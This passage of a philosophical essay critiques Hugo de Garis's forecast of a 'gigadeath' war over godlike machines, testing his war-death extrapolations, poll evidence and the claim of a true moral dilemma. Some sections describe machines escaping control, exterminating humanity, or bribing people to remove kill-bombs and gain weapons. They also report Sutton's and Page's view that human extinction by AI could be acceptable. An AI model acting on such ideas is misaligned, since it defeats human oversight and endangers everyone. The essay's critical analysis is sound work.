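The last condition concerns probability. The Terrans insist against the Cosmists that nobody can estimate the risk from artilects, but if so, they can't show that the risk is large enough to justify killing five million people. Not knowing what a machine will do is a good reason not to build it, but a much weaker reason to kill everyone who wants it built.

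These conditions might permit force against people who are about to build a dangerous artilect and can't be arrested, but they don't permit the purge that de Garis describes.

### The graph of war deaths

De Garis predicts billions of deaths by extending a graph of the death tolls from three wars. He gives 1 million dead for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He invites sceptics to extend the trend for themselves.

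The simplest way to do this is to assume that the death toll grows by the same percentage every year. If an early war killed *S* people in 1815 and a later one killed *D* in 1945, the projected toll for 2090, another 145 years on, is

*D* × (*D*/*S*)^(145/130)

If war deaths rise from 1 million to 50 million in 130 years, they grow by about 3.1 per cent a year, which gives 3.9 billion deaths in 2090. The same curve gives 22 million for 1918, close to de Garis's figure for the First World War, so extrapolating from his three points does produce gigadeath. If the 1945 figure is 100 million instead of 50 million, growth is 3.6 per cent a year and the projection is 17 billion, far more people than anyone expects to be alive then.

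The trouble is how much depends on the starting point. One million is a low figure for the Napoleonic Wars, which historians often estimate to have killed between three and six million people, including civilians. De Garis also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China that ended in 1864 and killed at least 20 million people by most estimates. The table shows the projected deaths in 2090 for several starting points:

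| Starting point | If the Second World War killed 50 million | If it killed 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million (1815) | 3.9 billion | 17 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars, 5 million (1815) | 650 million | 2.8 billion |
| Taiping Rebellion, 20 million (1864) | 260 million | 1.8 billion |
| First World War, 20 million (1918) | 6.9 billion | 570 billion |

Most of these projections reach a billion deaths, but the largest is about two thousand times the smallest and several times the number of people who have ever lived.

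The end point matters even more. De Garis was writing more than half a century after 1945, and no war since then had killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. By the highest common estimates, the war in the Congo that ended in 2003 killed about 5 million people, mostly through hunger and disease. A curve from 1 million deaths in 1815 to 5 million in 2003 reaches only about 10 million in 2090. This projection uses the same method as de Garis's and is no more reliable.

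### What the statistics of war show

Researchers who study the sizes of wars use data from many more than three. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb examined about two thousand years of conflicts. They found that a few enormous wars account for so much of the killing that the average death toll in the historical record probably understates the true danger. They also found no clear trend in the time between very large wars. They were arguing mainly against the view that war is dying out, but the lack of a trend counts equally against the view that it is steadily getting worse.

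Aaron Clauset reached a similar result in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The violent decades before 1945 and the calmer ones afterwards both fit a model in which the underlying risk of war never changes. He estimates that the calm would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

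The sizes of wars vary so much that three large wars can easily come in ascending order by chance. Wars don't have a characteristic size the way adults have a characteristic height, although de Garis calls gigadeath the "characteristic" death toll of a major war this century.

Clauset's figures also allow a rough estimate of how rare a gigadeath war would be. In his data, a war with ten times as many battle deaths is between three and four times rarer. A war as deadly as the Second World War, with about 17 million battle deaths, happened once in 180 years. A billion is about sixty times as many, so extending the same curve gives one such war in roughly 1,500 years, or about a 3 per cent chance in any fifty years. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any war that has happened and leaves out civil wars and famine. A 3 per cent chance of something so terrible is still frightening, but it is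 far from "almost certain".

De Garis could drop the graph and argue from the destructive power of nuclear weapons instead. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could ruin harvests and starve more than five billion people. That supports his claim that a major war *could* cause gigadeath, even one without artilects. But the estimate doesn't make such a war more likely, and the prospect of mass starvation gives both sides a strong reason to avoid one.

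### Lecture halls and opinion polls

De Garis cites the votes at the end of his talks as evidence that humanity will split into two camps. The larger side usually gets no more than 60 percent, and he thinks such an even split will make the war more bitter.

People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are probably more interested in them than most, and they vote just after hearing an enthusiast describe how magnificent the machines would be. Raising a hand commits them to nothing and doesn't show how strongly they feel. De Garis doesn't report how many people voted or abstained. Even an even split needn't lead to violence. Quebec's 1995 vote on independence came within about one percentage point of a tie, and no war followed. De Garis doesn't fully trust the votes himself, since he wrote in 2001 that most people would side with the Terrans once they were frightened enough.

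Representative polls suggest he was right about that. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published the survey closest to his question in October 2025. Of the 2,000 American adults surveyed, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation.

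Pollsters in 2026 have mostly asked about AI in general. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In a Public First poll for Politico, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

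None of this makes most Americans Terrans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults in its survey wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down rather than stop it, partly because they hoped for medical discoveries and wanted to stay ahead of China. A poll of one country is also weak evidence about humanity as a whole.

Such lopsided opinion counts against the 2008 version of the forecast, in which two well-matched camps fight for control of the earth, because a cautious side with a large majority can pass laws and doesn't need a coup. It doesn't rule out the 2001 version, in which the Cosmists lose the political argument everywhere and a few hundred of them carry on in secret.

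So far the opposition has mostly used ordinary politics. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. In April 2026, however, police in San Francisco arrested a man suspected of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. De Garis did predict attacks on the heads of AI companies, but this attack falls far short of the organized armed movement he described. The political parties have not divided into Terrans and Cosmists either. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

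### Two optimists

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who published de Garis's essay on his website, took the optimistic side in a debate with him in the BBC programme *Human V2.0*. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicts that people will gradually merge with their machines until no clear line separates the two. If he is right, there may never be two camps to fight a war, because most people will be partly machine by the time artilects exist.

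De Garis thinks merging with machines would prevent a war only if everyone changed at the same rate. Otherwise, the people who stayed behind would be frightened by the Cyborgs around them and strike sooner. This is a fair objection to the idea that merging guarantees peace. But people already differ greatly in how much technology they use, and those with less seldom try to kill those with more. For De Garis to be right, the differences would have to become both huge and frightening before most people had merged.

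Goertzel's disagreement is more awkward for de Garis, because Goertzel is also a Cosmist and set out his own version of Cosmism in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). De Garis says they share essentially the same vision, in which humanity is a stepping stone to artilects, but disagree about politics. Goertzel hopes the artilects will arrive peacefully. So wanting to build artilects doesn't commit anyone to fighting for them. A Cosmist who expects peace also has less reason to stockpile weapons, which would give the Terrans less reason to strike first.

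## Is the choice a real dilemma?

Philosophers use the word "dilemma" more strictly than everyday speech does, where it can mean any painful choice. According to Terrance McConnell's entry *Moral Dilemmas* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person faces a dilemma if she ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both. Neither obligation may override the other. Someone who misses a lunch appointment to pull a child out of a river does not face a dilemma, because the rescue plainly matters more. A standard example of a real dilemma comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a Nazi at Auschwitz makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses.

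Some philosophers deny that real dilemmas exist, because a moral code that requires two incompatible actions seems to contradict itself. Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*, answered with a card game. Two players each turn over a card, and the rules are that black beats red and high beats low. The rules conflict over a red ace and a black two, but the players could get through a whole deck without meeting such a pair, so the rules don't contradict each other. "Protect people" and "create things of great value" could likewise both be sound rules even if they conflicted over artilects. Marcus thought people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts seldom arise.

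### Who would face a dilemma

A Cosmist who accepts de Garis's valuation of artilects faces no dilemma, because that valuation makes building them right even if everyone dies. He may still grieve, as Agamemnon did, while knowing what he should do.

Someone with a strict person-affecting view has no dilemma either. She thinks an artilect that is never built misses nothing, so she sees no reason to build one for its own sake. She might still favour building artilects if they would cure the diseases of people already alive, but then she is weighing risks and benefits to the same people, as a patient does before an operation. That choice may be hard, but it involves no separate obligation to the artilect.

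De Garis's number therefore undermines his dilemma. Once he says how many people an artilect is worth, he can compare the two sides, and one will outweigh the other unless they are exactly equal.

A dilemma remains for someone who accepts part of each view. She believes that humanity ought to create artilects because they would make the world far better. She also believes that nobody may risk the lives of people who haven't agreed to it, and she can't weigh one obligation against the other. Joseph Raz described a test for such cases in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose she can't say that either choice is better, and then building improves slightly because the artilect would run for a billion and one years instead of a billion. If the choices had been equal, she would now prefer building. If she still can't decide, they weren't equal, and she has no common measure for comparing them.

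Or she may be unsure which view is right. McConnell distinguishes not knowing which obligation is stronger from a conflict in which neither is stronger. Not knowing can be just as painful, but it isn't a dilemma in the strict sense, because there may be a right answer that she hasn't found.

De Garis comes closest to a real dilemma in chapter 8 of the manuscript, where he replies to his critics. A newsletter had called him a "technoquack" for building the machines he warned about. In reply, he asks himself whether he would continue if he were certain that artilect research would lead to billions of deaths. Part of him would continue, thinking the universe is indifferent to humanity. Another part finds the idea "totally repulsive". He concludes that he and everyone else will have to live with "this horrific moral dilemma".

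De Garis is less settled here than in his essay from the same year, where he ranked the loss of the artilects as worse than human extinction. He also denies being the kind of Cosmist who could calmly sacrifice a billion people for one advanced artilect, although by either of his figures the artilect would be worth far more than those people. His unwillingness to go by these figures when he imagines the sacrifice makes his dilemma more believable, but it also gives readers reason to doubt the figures.

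### Seven possible outcomes

In that passage, pushing ahead leads to billions of deaths and stopping prevents them. His forecast is more complicated, because there could be a war without artilects or artilects without a war. Someone may or may not build artilects, people may or may not fight a war over them, and humanity may or may not die out, which gives eight combinations. The table leaves out the one in which humanity dies out without either artilects or a war, since that would need an unrelated cause.

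| Artilects? | War? | Extinction? | What de Garis would call it | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | "Deicide" | The Cosmists give up or obey a ban |
| No | Yes | No | "Deicide" and gigadeath | The Terrans win the war |
| No | Yes | Yes | "Deicide", gigadeath and extinction | The war kills everyone |
| Yes | No | No | Neither deicide nor gigadeath | The artilects leave people alone |
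| Yes | No | Yes | Extinction without an artilect war | The artilects escape control before anyone fights |
| Yes | Yes | No | Gigadeath | The Cosmists win, and the artilects are harmless |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Gigadeath and extinction | The artilects exterminate the survivors |

Deicide and gigadeath could both happen, or neither might, although the phrase "deicide or gigadeath" suggests that exactly one must. Both would happen if the Terrans won a war that killed billions of people, and neither would happen if harmless artilects arrived peacefully.

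De Garis considers the peaceful outcome himself. In one of the eight scenarios at the end of chapter 8, people get used to artilects gradually, and the artilects then outgrow them and leave the planet. He calls this "definitely a plausible scenario" but says it is so risky that no responsible Terran leader would allow it. The risk may explain why the Terrans would fight, but by calling the scenario plausible, de Garis concedes that humanity could escape both deicide and gigadeath.

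De Garis is more dismissive of the idea that Cosmism could become so unpopular that it dies out. He says that some Cosmists will always remain, and that a few hundred committed geniuses would be enough to build artilects. He also doesn't believe that the Terrans could win by killing only a few million Cosmists before they organize. He expects the Cosmists to see the struggle coming first, because they understand the technology.

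Refusing to build artilects may not prevent the war. In de Garis's asteroid story, governments ban artilects first, and the ban drives the Cosmists into hiding with their weapons. Suppose the war would kill four billion people, and the chance of war is 20 per cent with a ban and 30 per cent with open building. The ban would then save 400 million lives on average, rather than four billion, not counting anyone the artilects might kill. If the ban provoked more fighting than it prevented, it would add to the deaths from war.

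### A terrible war and the end of humanity

The table separates deaths in the war from extinction because they differ morally even when the death tolls are close. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he considered the difference between the two wars "very much greater".

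With eight billion people alive, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million. The larger war would kill those 80 million too, which adds only about one per cent to the death toll. But the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, while the larger war would leave no one to do so. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and Parfit pointed out that the earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

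Parfit expected utilitarians to agree because they would regret the lost happiness, and he expected the same of people who care most about science, art and moral progress. Someone with a strict person-affecting view would disagree. She would consider the larger war worse because it kills 80 million more people, but she would not count the loss of future generations.

De Garis makes a similar comparison. He thinks humanity has a better chance of surviving a war among humans than an attack by artilects. A Terran who agrees with Parfit could therefore accept an appalling war to remove a fairly small risk of extinction. This makes Parfit's comparison dangerous when used by anyone who overestimates that risk or forgets that the war might also kill everyone.

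The comparison only partly supports the Terrans. Nobody survives Parfit's larger war, but artilects that exterminated humanity would still exist and might go on doing science for a billion years. A Cosmist can say that what Parfit valued would then continue without us. A Terran who mourns the lost science and art has to explain why only human work counts, or give evidence that the artilects wouldn't care about science or art.

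Both camps should nevertheless agree that the worst outcome in the table is a war that kills everyone before any artilect exists. The Terrans would lose humanity and the Cosmists would never build their godlike machines, so both have an interest in avoiding such a war.

### Who would be responsible for the war

The Terrans strike first in de Garis's 2008 account, so it isn't obvious that the Cosmists, who build the artilects, are responsible for the deaths. In 1957, mobs threatened nine black students trying to enter a white high school in Little Rock, Arkansas. The students could foresee the violence, but the mobs were to blame for it. If building artilects is as innocent as going to school, the Cosmists aren't responsible for a war that the Terrans start out of fear.

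On the other hand, suppose a bank robber threatens the staff, a guard shoots at him and the bullet kills a customer. The robber shares the blame because he had no right to create the danger. Cosmists would be more like the robber if they were about to impose a serious risk of extinction on people who had refused it.

Whether the builders are to blame for their opponents' violence depends partly on whether they were entitled to build. A Terran would be arguing in a circle if he said that building is wrong because of the war and that the builders are to blame for the war because building is wrong. He needs a separate objection to building, such as the risk of extermination. But even people who are entitled to act should sometimes hold back. If a gunman threatens to kill hostages unless a politician cancels a speech, she has a strong reason to cancel it, even though the gunman would be the murderer.

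The Cosmists are also responsible for how they respond to an attack. In the asteroid story, their secret weapon would kill billions, perhaps by releasing tiny self-copying machines that eat all the earth's plants. De Garis adds that the colonists would see missiles coming in time to escape to other asteroids, and might then take revenge on the earth. If they can escape, they don't need to starve the earth to save themselves. Threatening to do so might deter an attack, but carrying out the threat would be mass murder, and they would have caused nearly all of the gigadeath.

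De Garis feels partly responsible for the suffering he predicts, because he considers evolutionary engineering his own invention and thinks people will need it to build godlike machines. He is at most a distant contributor, since other people would have to build the machines and still others would have to choose to fight over them.

### Who is choosing?

When de Garis says that "humanity" must choose, he treats humanity as one person who can say yes or no. In his forecast, nobody can decide for everyone in that way. Nearly every country eventually bans artilects, and a few hundred people go ahead anyway. Refusal works only if every group refuses, because one group that builds artilects makes the choice for everybody.

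In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyse this kind of situation. Suppose 100 laboratories could each build an artilect, and each wants to do so only if it is safe. It isn't safe, but each laboratory has a one per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 63 per cent, although almost all of them judge correctly. The outcome depends on the most optimistic laboratory, so one that knows it is alone in wanting to build has a reason to distrust its own judgement.

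De Garis also moves too quickly from his own mixed feelings to a conflict between two groups. A Cosmist engineer may be sure she ought to build godlike machines, while a Terran minister is sure he ought to stop her. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, the heroine is sure she must bury her brother, and King Creon is sure he must forbid it. Antigone can be right without being in a dilemma, and so can the engineer or the minister. The engineer and the minister need a fair way to settle their disagreement, which is a political problem.

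The votes at de Garis's lectures don't show whether his audiences contain two firm camps or mostly people who are torn. De Garis thinks most people are ambivalent about artilects, and an ambivalent audience would also split roughly in half. People who see merit in both sides are usually more willing to compromise than people who are sure.

### Can something inevitable be a choice?

A person can't be obliged to refuse if refusing is impossible. De Garis nevertheless wrote in the 2001 essay both that humanity should have the chance to stop artilects and that their rise is probably inevitable.

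In the 2008 paper, de Garis explains that building artilects is inevitable "because we will choose to do it". This kind of inevitability does not remove the dilemma. A father may know that his daughter will choose ice cream over spinach, but she still chooses it. If people are certain to build artilects because they want to, they are responsible for the result.

Economic and military pressure is a more serious problem. De Garis expects neither the United States nor China to stop while the other continues. He expects weapons laboratories to become more secretive as public opposition grows, and they may start to hire only Cosmists. In civilian life, he predicts "creeping Cosmism", in which every institution wants its computers to be a little smarter, and each small improvement brings godlike machines closer without anyone deciding to build them.

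Even so, governments that can't safely stop alone may be able to stop together. In 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries agreed to ban biological weapons. The Soviet Union went on making them in secret on a huge scale, so the example also supports de Garis's fears. Rivals can agree to give up a weapon, but they need a way to check that everyone has done so. Each country therefore has an obligation to seek an agreement, even if it has none to disarm alone.

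De Garis himself expects such a stop, in the form of a worldwide ban after some disaster, but he doubts that a ban can last forever. That doubt is reasonable, because a ban with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each generation would have only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten.

People might never get to make the choice if machines improve too quickly. De Garis thinks there would be no time for a proper debate if they went from the first signs of intelligence to explosive growth in less than about five years. He expects this to take at least ten years. If he is wrong and it happens too fast for a debate, the builders will have decided for everyone, perhaps without realizing it.

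### Between yes and no

De Garis admits that he describes the two camps in "stark, black and white terms, for dramatic effect". He expects most people to have some sympathy with both. But he insists that a yes-or-no decision must come at some point.

A decision to build artilects may be irreversible, but a refusal can be overturned later, because people alive today can't stop their great-grandchildren from building them. So if refusing is a kind of deicide, no generation commits it alone unless it also destroys its descendants' ability to choose.

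#### Delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that humanity loses trillions of possible lives for every second it delays settling the nearby galaxies. He still put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of even a few centuries wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

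A Cosmist can use the same arithmetic. If an artilect could run for a billion years, waiting a century would lose about one ten-millionth of its life. The wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one in ten million, perhaps by preventing a war that would leave nobody to build the artilect. But if waiting also made a permanent ban one per cent more likely, the expected loss from that would be about 100,000 times the loss from the delay. The Cosmist should therefore worry much more about a permanent ban than about a long moratorium.

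People already alive have more reason to want artilects soon. Bostrom accepted that speed matters more if only existing people count. About 60 million people die every year. If artilects would be safe and helpful, delaying them would mean that some people die whom they could have saved, though nobody knows how many.

Delay also helps only if people learn something from it, and de Garis gives conflicting forecasts about whether they would. In his chapter on the Terrans, he says builders will always have to evolve artilects and will never be able to predict how the artilects behave. In the first chapter, he hopes that neuroscience will produce an "intelligence theory" that lets engineers rely more on design and less on evolution. If that theory arrives, people who waited for it may understand the danger much better than people who didn't.

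#### A limit on intelligence

One of de Garis's correspondents proposed building useful machines but stopping just short of conscious artilects. Engineers would put each machine in front of a mirror and destroy it if it recognized itself. De Garis replied that many Cosmists would consider this murder, and that the proposal ignored their religious longing to create gods.

The word "murder" might fit the mirror test, since the machine would already exist, but that is no reason to build such a machine. De Garis's other reply explains why Cosmists would be disappointed, but not why people need anything beyond the useful machines. A limit would still mean not building artilects, but people would give up far less than if they banned artificial intelligence.

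His better objection is practical. If people could build artilects in their basements, as he supposes, governments would have to spy on private homes to enforce the limit.

A limit also raises a problem for the Cosmists, who would need to say when they had built enough. In chapter 7, de Garis imagines that artilects might invent "femtolects", creatures made from parts far smaller than atoms. A femtolect could process a trillion trillion times as much information as an artilect of the same size. He expects the artilects to quarrel over whether to build femtolects, which might exterminate them, just as people quarrelled over artilects.

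Suppose the artilects refused to build beings superior to themselves because they wanted to survive. If such a refusal is a kind of deicide, the Cosmists' gods would be guilty of it. If the artilects may protect themselves this way, it is hard to see why people may not. A Cosmist could answer that artilects are valuable enough to deserve protection and people aren't, but femtolects would outrank artilects by as much as artilects outrank us. Building artilects wouldn't fulfill the supposed duty to build gods, since there might always be a greater god to build.

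#### Sending the Cosmists away

By 2001, de Garis had lost faith in his earlier idea of sending the Cosmists to a distant planet. In the manuscript, he has the Terrans threaten to "vaporize" any colony that declares independence.

De Garis still says that one version, in which the artilects leave the solar system, "might just be the one that happens". He then argues against it on the grounds that the earth would have billions of brains working on the pursuit and could build missiles that accelerate faster than a human crew could bear. His argument is about whether the Cosmists could escape, and he assumes that the Terrans would want to chase them. If the Terrans were willing to let them go, both camps could have most of what they want.

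Sending the Cosmists to another star has a moral advantage, because the colonists would accept the initial danger themselves. It would still endanger everyone else if the artilects came back. De Garis also doubts that people will be able to reach even the nearest star, 4.3 light years away, this century, so for now the plan would amount to a delay.

#### Becoming the artilects

Cyborgs hope to avoid the choice by turning people into artilects. De Garis doubts that everyone would change at the same rate, but he admits that a future in which everyone changes willingly is "harder to judge". He also thinks Terrans might find a computer that runs a copied human brain less alien than an artilect built from scratch.

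Even if everyone changed, it isn't clear anyone would survive. De Garis imagines himself growing into an artilect the size of an asteroid and asks what "I" would then mean. He suspects his old self would be lost in the new one and, in a sense, die. Someone who changed slowly might disagree, just as an adult can consider herself the same person she was as a toddler.

If de Garis is right, the human species could disappear in this way without anybody exterminating it. But people who chose the change for themselves would not be wronged the way an artilect's victims would be. "Extinction" in the table therefore covers events that differ greatly in how wrong they are. The mother who puts an implant in her newborn's brain is a harder case, because the baby can't consent.

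#### Building with safeguards

Other readers suggested ways to build artilects safely. One wanted a bomb inside each machine. De Garis answered that people couldn't easily destroy an artilect spread across a network, any more than they could destroy the Internet without ruining millions of lives. He added that an intelligent machine might offer someone a cure for cancer in return for removing the bomb. Another reader advised keeping weapons away from artilects, and de Garis again expected the machines to bribe people. He thought cutting a machine off from the world would help but would also make it useless.

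These are good reasons not to rely on any one safeguard, but they don't show that safeguards make no difference. A safeguard can be worth having even if someone might find a way around it.

De Garis has the Terrans reject every safeguard that leaves some risk, even though he concedes that the chance of extermination "may be remote". An effective ban would remove the risk from artilects, but people could still die out in a nuclear war or in a war to enforce the ban. Someone who wants humanity to survive should therefore compare the total risk of extinction under each policy, not just the risk from artilects.

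### A better version of the dilemma

De Garis's argument works better without the dead god, the trillion trillion lives and the certain war:

1. Artilects might bring about something of very great value, and people have a reason to want this even if its absence would wrong nobody.
2. Building them would expose everyone alive to a risk of death that many people have not accepted.
3. No known safeguard removes that risk, and nothing could compensate people who died.
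4. Waiting may reduce the risk, but the possible good remains out of reach for as long as people wait.
5. So people must either gamble with the security of those who already exist or give up, at least for now, a chance of something great.

This version describes a choice under risk, without claiming that humanity does something monstrous whichever way it decides. The choice is a dilemma in the strict sense only if humanity has an obligation to build artilects that the duty to protect people doesn't override. The reason to build them seems weaker than that. People have strong reasons to write great symphonies and cure diseases, but nobody may risk strangers' lives without limit to do so.

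Whether the choice is a real dilemma depends heavily on the size of the risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means an average of eight million deaths, not counting anyone who might have lived later. Few people would impose that on others for the sake of a being that doesn't exist yet. If the chance were one in a trillion, refusing to build the machine would seem too cautious, since societies let planes fly over houses without asking everyone underneath. Somewhere between these figures, a person who cares about both sides might be unable to say which matters more.

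Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who benefits. Passengers and the people living under a flight path mostly belong to the same society, and most of them gain something from air travel. The people at risk from artilects would have much less reason to accept them if artilects mainly benefited themselves. If artilects would cure diseases and leave everyone free to live as before, many Terrans might accept a risk they would refuse for the sake of a machine's own happiness.

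If the Terrans are right that nobody can estimate the risk realistically, nobody can tell whether it is small enough to make the choice difficult. That uncertainty counts more against the Cosmists, because they want to expose other people to the danger. Someone who wants to test a new explosive in a city should first show that it won't destroy the city, and until she can, the residents are entitled to refuse.

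## How have others answered the choice between artilects and humanity?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, answered de Garis's question in *Mind Children* (1988), before de Garis had asked it. He described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would work for people for a while and then seek their own fortunes, while people "silently fade away" like aged parents. Moravec didn't think this would be a disaster, and some prominent people in AI agree with him.

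### Machines as descendants

According to Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Moravec expects people to enjoy a "comfortable tribalism" while the machines develop, then upload their minds (copy them into computers) and live there forever. In his view, the machines may even simulate dead people accurately enough to bring them back.

Moravec can be cheerful about this because he thinks a person is a pattern in a brain, and that a computer running the same pattern would be the same person. De Garis suspects that his old self would die if he became an artilect. A simple case supports him. Suppose a machine copies a woman's mind without harming her. She and the copy can hold a conversation, so they seem to be two people, and when she dies a month later, the copy's survival doesn't extend her life. If that is right, uploading doesn't save anyone's life, though it leaves behind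 something like a child.

Moravec also sees little reason to fear a fight with the machines. He argues that antisocial software would sell poorly and that companies would soon stop making it. That may hold for household robots, whose buyers want them to be safe. But armies pay for software that kills people, and de Garis expects military rivalry to drive the development of artilects even more than trade does.

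Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has gone further than Moravec in arguing that people should welcome their successors. He shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error. In a talk in February, Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urged people to embrace it with courage and pride. He had explained why he thinks it inevitable in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, recorded for a podcast in 2025. His argument has four steps:

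1. No organization speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people who have enhanced themselves with it, will succeed present-day humanity. De Garis would accept the second and third steps. The fourth is doubtful within our own species, since the cleverest people seldom run countries, but it is more plausible when humans are compared with gorillas. The first describes a political situation that people could try to change, but Sutton doesn't want them to. In the 2026 talk, he warned against centralized control based on fear and recommended decentralized cooperation. He therefore opposes the kind of agreement whose absence, in his argument, helps make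 succession inevitable.

Even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that people should welcome it, just as the certainty of death doesn't oblige anyone to be proud of dying.

Sutton also welcomes it for a separate reason, that a universe with better minds may be a better universe. In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. He said there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He thought human extinction "would be OK" if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

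Sutton's answer is conditional, and he didn't claim that people are holding anything back. But he gives no sign of finding his view monstrous, whereas de Garis concedes that ranking artilects above humanity is monstrous in human terms.

Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing. De Garis similarly asks in the manuscript why he shouldn't build an artilect and treat it as "my own child". But parents can do without the button because a child grows up among billions of people of roughly equal strength, including police officers. If a couple knew that their next baby had a one in ten chance of killing everybody on earth, few people would call the decision to have it a private matter. The couple would also be deciding before there was a child to turn off, and humanity is in the same position with artilects.

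The *Wall Street Journal* essay calls people with views like Sutton's the "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and includes Google co-founder Larry Page among them. Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) recounts an argument in which Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution" and said it would be wrong to restrain it. When Elon Musk worried about what would happen to people, Page accused him of being a "speciesist".

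Nobody knows how common such views are. According to the essay, Jaron Lanier, one of the technologists whose warnings Goertzel compared with de Garis's, said he often heard them from AI researchers at dinners and parties. Some said that having children gives people an excessive commitment to the human species. Lanier thinks the idea is crazy and believes that the few people who hold it have great influence. This is one man's recollection of social conversations, where people say things they wouldn't act on.

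De Garis expects a war among human beings, but none of these optimists does. Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist writer, did consider the possibility. *Transhumanism's Dark Side* (Abbott, 2012) quotes him as saying that education and civilization are gradually making people gentler, so Cosmists wouldn't start the fighting. But in de Garis's scenario the Terrans strike first, out of fear, and gentle Cosmists could still frighten them. If a leading AI researcher said that human extinction might be acceptable, a Terran would be right to trust that researcher's safety promises a little less.

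### "Which side are you on?"

Page's word "speciesist" comes from the debate about animals. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 for prejudice in favour of one's own species, and Peter Singer made it famous. Both men meant it to sound like "racism". Bernard Williams, whose account of Agamemnon helps explain de Garis's horror, thought the comparison was a mistake. He defended loyalty to humanity in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006.

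Williams first argues that nothing is important or trivial to the universe, human beings included, because the universe has no point of view. He is answering the argument, which people sometimes make, that human beings are so tiny and short-lived that it is vain to treat them as especially important. People care about one another from a human point of view, and Williams thinks they needn't apologize for that.

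This is a good reply to the Cosmists' "big picture" argument. De Garis writes in the manuscript that the universe "wouldn't give a damn" if the human race were wiped out. The same would be true of artilects, so a Cosmist can't use the universe's indifference to dismiss human lives and then claim that a future without artilects would be a cosmic tragedy. He has to say who would be right to care about artilects, and why.

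Williams then argues that loyalty to humanity differs from racism. Racists rarely offer a person's colour as their whole reason for treating him badly. They usually add that people of his colour are lazy or stupid, which is false. When a passer-by says she pulled a stranger out of a canal because "it's a human being", she is giving her actual reason, and it doesn't rest on a false belief.

Williams's best-known example is close to de Garis's story. Wise and benevolent aliens come to Earth, study human history carefully and conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without us. Some people might be persuaded by the aliens' case. Williams thought the appropriate question to ask those people was "Which side are you on?"

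Singer replied that people have asked this question in every war and ethnic conflict to silence doubters. A German who hid a Jewish family in 1943 was right to do so, though he was on the wrong side by the standards of many of his neighbours. Singer would rather be on the side of whoever does the most good. The Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu also criticized Williams, in a 2009 essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?" He was writing about enhanced beings, and he denied that belonging to the human species determines how much anyone matters.

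Singer is right that loyalty can't justify everything. If a harmless artilect already existed and could suffer, "it isn't one of us" would be a poor reason to torture it. Williams could agree, because he didn't think loyalty to humanity permitted cruelty to animals. Loyalty may permit a mother to save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but it doesn't permit her to kill the stranger's child to get a kidney for her own.

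The Terrans, however, hardly need Williams's argument. Suppose a laboratory planned to breed a race of superior human beings who might exterminate everybody else. People would object just as strongly, even though the new race would belong to their own species, because they might be killed. Someone who refuses to die for an artilect is no more a speciesist than someone who refuses to die for a stranger with a higher IQ. Page's accusation therefore doesn't apply to most of the Terran case. Loyalty to humanity matters mainly in Moravec's version, where humanity comes to an end without the machines killing anyone. A Terran who objects to that has to explain why it is good that human beings in particular exist.

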